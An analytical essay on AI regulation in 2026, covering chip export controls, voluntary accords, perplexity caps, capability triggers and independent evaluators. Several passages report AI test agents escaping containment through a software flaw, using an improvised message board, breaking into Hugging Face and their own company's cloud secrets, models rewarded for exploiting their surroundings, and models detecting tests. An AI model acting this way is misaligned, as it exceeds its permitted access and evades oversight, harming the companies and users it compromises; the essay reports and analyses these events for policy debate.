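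On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips through data centres in third countries. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay its next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies lost that entire third, a training run that would have taken six months with all their computing power would take nine.

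Forecasts made since then suggest a delay of months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there are no results yet.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. As with 40-bit encryption, the government first encouraged a weaker product for export and then changed its mind. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect a faster shift to domestic chips. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile, but American critics of the policy predict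 the same shift.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though by less than their supporters hoped. The controls are hard to call premature, since they left American developers free to continue. The clearer mistake was leaving the rental route open for four years while Chinese companies built their plans around it.

### Warnings before the July break-in

The case that governments are now acting too late rests mainly on events since July 2026. That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes when agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?*.

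The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal data and several passwords or similar credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. Nobody was hurt. Neither company has published a total cost. Amodei treats the incident as a grave warning but calls the economic damage "minimal".

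OpenAI had about seven weeks to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in mid-July. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's agents got into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

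OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, but these involved the same behaviour that later caused the trouble, in the same tests at the same company. Stopping the test for a few days in June would have done very little harm. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around broken tools by exploiting their surroundings, so one bad decision by the staff on duty doesn't fully explain the problem.

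The incident also showed that existing restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A defender without the equipment to run such a model might have lost time.

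Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, and it should not be counted as damage that has already happened. But similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and Meta make it harder to dismiss the July break-in as one company's carelessness.

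### Attacks since September

Criminals are already using AI for hacking. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers combined automated hacking programs with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts were seeing many more security holes but no matching rise in attacks.

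The best numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least eight times the spring rate. Many of these attacks probably involved AI, but some may not have, and the number of reports does not measure how much harm the attacks did. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

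No good estimate exists yet of the money lost or of how many attacks would have failed without AI. The NCSC says that attackers are using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and that the hacking programs give them no ability they could not have got elsewhere. This suggests that harm has increased, but that organisations can limit the increase by fixing known weaknesses.

It is also unclear which restriction would have prevented it. Limits on the most capable American models would have done little about attackers who use cheap open ones. A ban on publishing powerful models might have helped if Chinese developers had followed it too, but it would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to defend itself.

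But the risk is growing quickly. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, says that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation for every organisation. Evidence from November may already understate the danger.

### Promises in place of rules

The American government's main response has been a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

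1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

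The outside audits resemble those Newsom vetoed exactly two years earlier, except that they carry no penalties. Voluntary promises can still be useful, especially if auditors publish their findings. But the lead industry also accepted a voluntary limit in 1926, and health officials never followed up with research.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November, has the support of more countries but is no stricter. Six countries and ten companies signed, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

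Congress has had a more direct option since April, when a Democratic and a Republican representative drafted a bill to require safety testing. They drafted it on the day Anthropic announced it was holding back Mythos. Parekh reports that by late September neither that bill nor dozens of others had advanced.

The warnings are now credible enough to call this a delay, but it is much harder to show that it has caused serious harm. A testing requirement might not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them. Rules on how securely companies must contain their tests and how soon they must report an escape would have been more relevant. The chairman of the House committee responsible for AI legislation does not expect a vote until next year.

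## Can rules be written so that either mistake is cheap?

In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Supersonic aircraft create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had arranged eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for about six months, and roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not live with the booms.

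The ban was reasonable for the aircraft of 1973. But it limited speed instead of noise, so it also covered quiet supersonic aircraft, and it set no date for review. It was 2018 before Congress told the FAA to review the ban every two years. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew a test aircraft slightly faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard.

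Nobody knows how much the ban on supersonic flight over the United States held back aviation. Concorde burned so much fuel that a quieter successor might have failed anyway, but the ban gave companies little reason to design one. A noise limit would have protected residents just as well and given engineers a target to design for.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A law with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so opponents of an outdated rule don't have to win the vote they would normally need to remove it.

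Legislators often renew temporary laws with little change. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree.

A president can also get around an expiry date. The law behind the Commerce Department's export controls expired in August 1994, but President Clinton declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force. They were still in force more than two years later, when he moved commercial encryption to the department's list at the end of 1996.

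An expiry date reduces the harm from a premature restriction, but it can also let a useful rule lapse by accident. In July 2023 the US government lost its power to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants because Congress had not renewed the programme in time.

A scheduled review avoids that gap because the rule stays in force while experts re-examine it. Reviews worked well for the Montreal Protocol, whose members could tighten the limits on CFCs through adjustments. The NIH also loosened its gene-splicing guidelines quickly once it had a procedure for revising them. In both cases, someone had the power to change the rule and wanted to. The supersonic ban, however, stayed in place for years after Congress ordered reviews.

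Reviews of AI rules would have to be far more frequent than those under the Montreal Protocol, whose expert panels report at least every four years. At the recent pace, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so even at an annual review, the rule would often have been written for much weaker models. An agency that could amend the details within weeks would keep up better, but companies would find it harder to plan and would have more chances to lobby.

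### Rules that depend on test results

A government can also say what developers must show before they go further. Companies usually try a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, and regulators can stop the trials at any stage. A harmful drug injures fewer people this way, and a good one can proceed without a new law.

Companies can cheat by designing a product to pass the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. AI models can also sometimes detect tests, even when their developers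 are not trying to cheat.

Amodei wants to make tests of frontier models compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
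2. Government agencies or licensed outside groups test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or stop internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
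5. Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry, which Amodei calls pacing.

Amodei says that any decision to block a model should follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. This partly addresses Cochrane's fear of censorship. But if officials could stop internal training, a mistaken decision would still do much more harm than if they could only require a report.

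A test-based rule also becomes a ban in practice if nobody can design a test that a safe model would pass. Henderson's 1925 proposal that manufacturers prove their products harmless had the same weakness.

### Limits triggered by a measurement

A trigger sets out in advance what developers must do once a technology reaches a certain level. The rule imposes almost no burden if the technology never reaches that level, and if it does, nobody loses months arguing about whether to act.

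But the measurement can quickly go out of date. From 1998, American companies had to notify the government before exporting a computer that could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit. In 1999 Apple used the export controls to advertise a desktop computer. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion.

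Many AI rules use a similar trigger, the amount of computing needed to train a model. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing code. Epoch AI, a research group, says that pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the computing when Europe drafted its AI Act, so the amount of computing used in pretraining was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since found other ways to improve models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing laws on an assumption that might no longer hold.

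Anthropic's recent models suggest that a computing trigger can miss some frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so some of these models may not be covered.

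Test scores also become less useful over time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A rule triggered by a score of 95 per cent might therefore never take effect.

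### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model reads *N* pieces of text and gives each correct next piece a probability *p*, its perplexity is

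exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*).

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles: superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) should have evolving limits on its capability relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards and as human abilities grew.

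The plan leaves the hardest choices open. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They tie the first threshold only to people's ability to keep monitoring the models. In a 2026 commentary, the education writer Stephen Downes calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but it is fair to say that the plan would not currently hold anyone to a limit.

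Limiting perplexity does have an advantage over limiting computing power. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, including the improvements to pretraining that a limit on perplexity would catch.

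Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score for general ability.

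| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, he objects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents.

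Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but independent researchers share several of his concerns. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but catching subtler ones might require a close look at the training data and methods.

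Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity could slow AI progress. Across 19 models with published weights, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. This implies that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be between 35 and 75 per cent of the uncapped rate. A cap might slow progress less in practice, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

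Larsen and colleagues still support the cap as a first step, because companies could add other limits later. That seems right if they do add them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measurements are closer to the dangers than perplexity is, but they would be harder to define and compare across companies.

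### Triggers that fire too late

Even a good measurement may give too little warning. According to Epoch AI, the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, with growth speeding up in about April 2024. Anyone who had used the old trend to set a trigger just before then would have seen it reached in roughly half the time they expected.

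If a capability doubles steadily every *D* months and safeguards take *T* months to prepare, the trigger has to be a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) below the dangerous level. The table uses the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons and a doubling time half as long.

| Time needed to prepare | Margin if doubling takes 3.6 months | Margin if doubling takes 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
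| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times |

Suppose a model became dangerous once it could do tasks that take a skilled person 1,000 hours. If preparing takes a year and the length of tasks models can do doubles at the faster rate, the trigger would have to be set at ten hours, which the best public models have already passed. Stopping development that early would restrict many harmless models. A less restrictive approach is to use an early trigger for preparations, such as better security and more staff for monitoring, and a later one for limits on the models themselves.

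### Slowing down without stopping

A limit on how fast a technology can improve lets development continue but leaves more time to notice problems. If the danger proves small, people still get the benefits, but later. Governments have rarely set such limits, so most of the historical evidence comes from limits on use. The EPA's schedule for removing lead from petrol in the 1980s worked well, partly because refiners knew the next limit in advance. The European Community's 1980 cap on CFC capacity was too loose to have much effect.

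Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. To slow recursive self-improvement, he suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

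A fixed 14-day wait matters more as development accelerates. If each model took 90 days to build with help from the last one, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16 per cent. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the wait would double the cycle, and if AI cut it to two days, the wait would make the cycle eight times as long. These figures assume that work on the next model can't start without the new one. In practice, older models could do some of that work during the wait. A company could also avoid the rule by deciding that its new model was not "significantly" better.

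Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). At the growth rate METR reports, time horizons increase by about 30 per cent in six weeks. OpenAI says it paused training and tests of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Neither company can yet show how much these steps improved safety.

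Almost every way of slowing AI also risks some form of what researchers call an overhang, where the slowdown stores up faster progress for later. Developers might keep discovering better training methods that a limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, capabilities could jump. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress on training methods too, but they note that a temporary slowdown is harmful only if the later surge outweighs the time gained.

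The proof by Koh and Sanguanmoo supports speed limits that change with the evidence, but it relies on a regulator who can measure and enforce them. Under a voluntary system, companies would have to do both themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. In a later essay, Amodei concedes part of this by calling for legislation and warning that one company could put everyone at risk by defecting. Legislation would remove a company's power to drop its promises, though Anthropic would still have helped to write the rules.

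Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI is a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a fixed prohibition. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's terms are broad enough to cover systems already in use.

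A ban on traits could repeat the mistake of the supersonic rule, which prohibited a speed when the problem was noise. It would outlaw safe systems that have a listed trait and might allow dangerous ones that have none. If the list proved wrong, Congress would have to pass another law to fix it.

Still, people who expect superintelligence to cause irreversible disaster have good reason to want a rule that is hard to loosen. Companies under commercial pressure could persuade themselves, or a regulator, that each new safeguard justified raising a flexible limit. A ban would also give the public something definite to enforce. How much harm it would do depends heavily on how narrowly legislators define what they prohibit. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban is much closer to Amodei's speed limit than to the original bill.

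### Monitoring before there is a problem

Monitoring costs little compared with a ban, and it can shorten the delay in responding if a technology proves harmful. British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Without that record, they could not have shown how far ozone levels had fallen. By contrast, national surveys of lead in Americans' blood began more than 50 years after leaded petrol went on sale.

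Good monitoring can catch a harm quickly and still leave officials with a difficult decision about whether to restrict the product. In 1998, American doctors began giving babies a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, a national reporting system set up nine years earlier had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage. Officials suspended the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it in October. But rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries, where the vaccine's benefits would probably have far outweighed this rare side effect, and other rotavirus vaccines did not become widely available until years later.

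People also have to act on what monitoring finds. NASA's software flagged the first satellite readings of the ozone hole as probable errors, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. An alarm is more useful if staff agree beforehand who must stop the test.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide this kind of monitoring inside AI companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees such access in October. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Without similar government backing, he expects evaluators to become like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's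 misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

Pay is another problem. Karpf points to advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside may eventually apply to join them, but paying evaluators high salaries from the company's own funds creates a conflict of interest. A law could reduce both problems by charging every frontier developer a fee to fund well-paid public inspectors, and giving them the right to publish safety findings that reveal no trade secrets.
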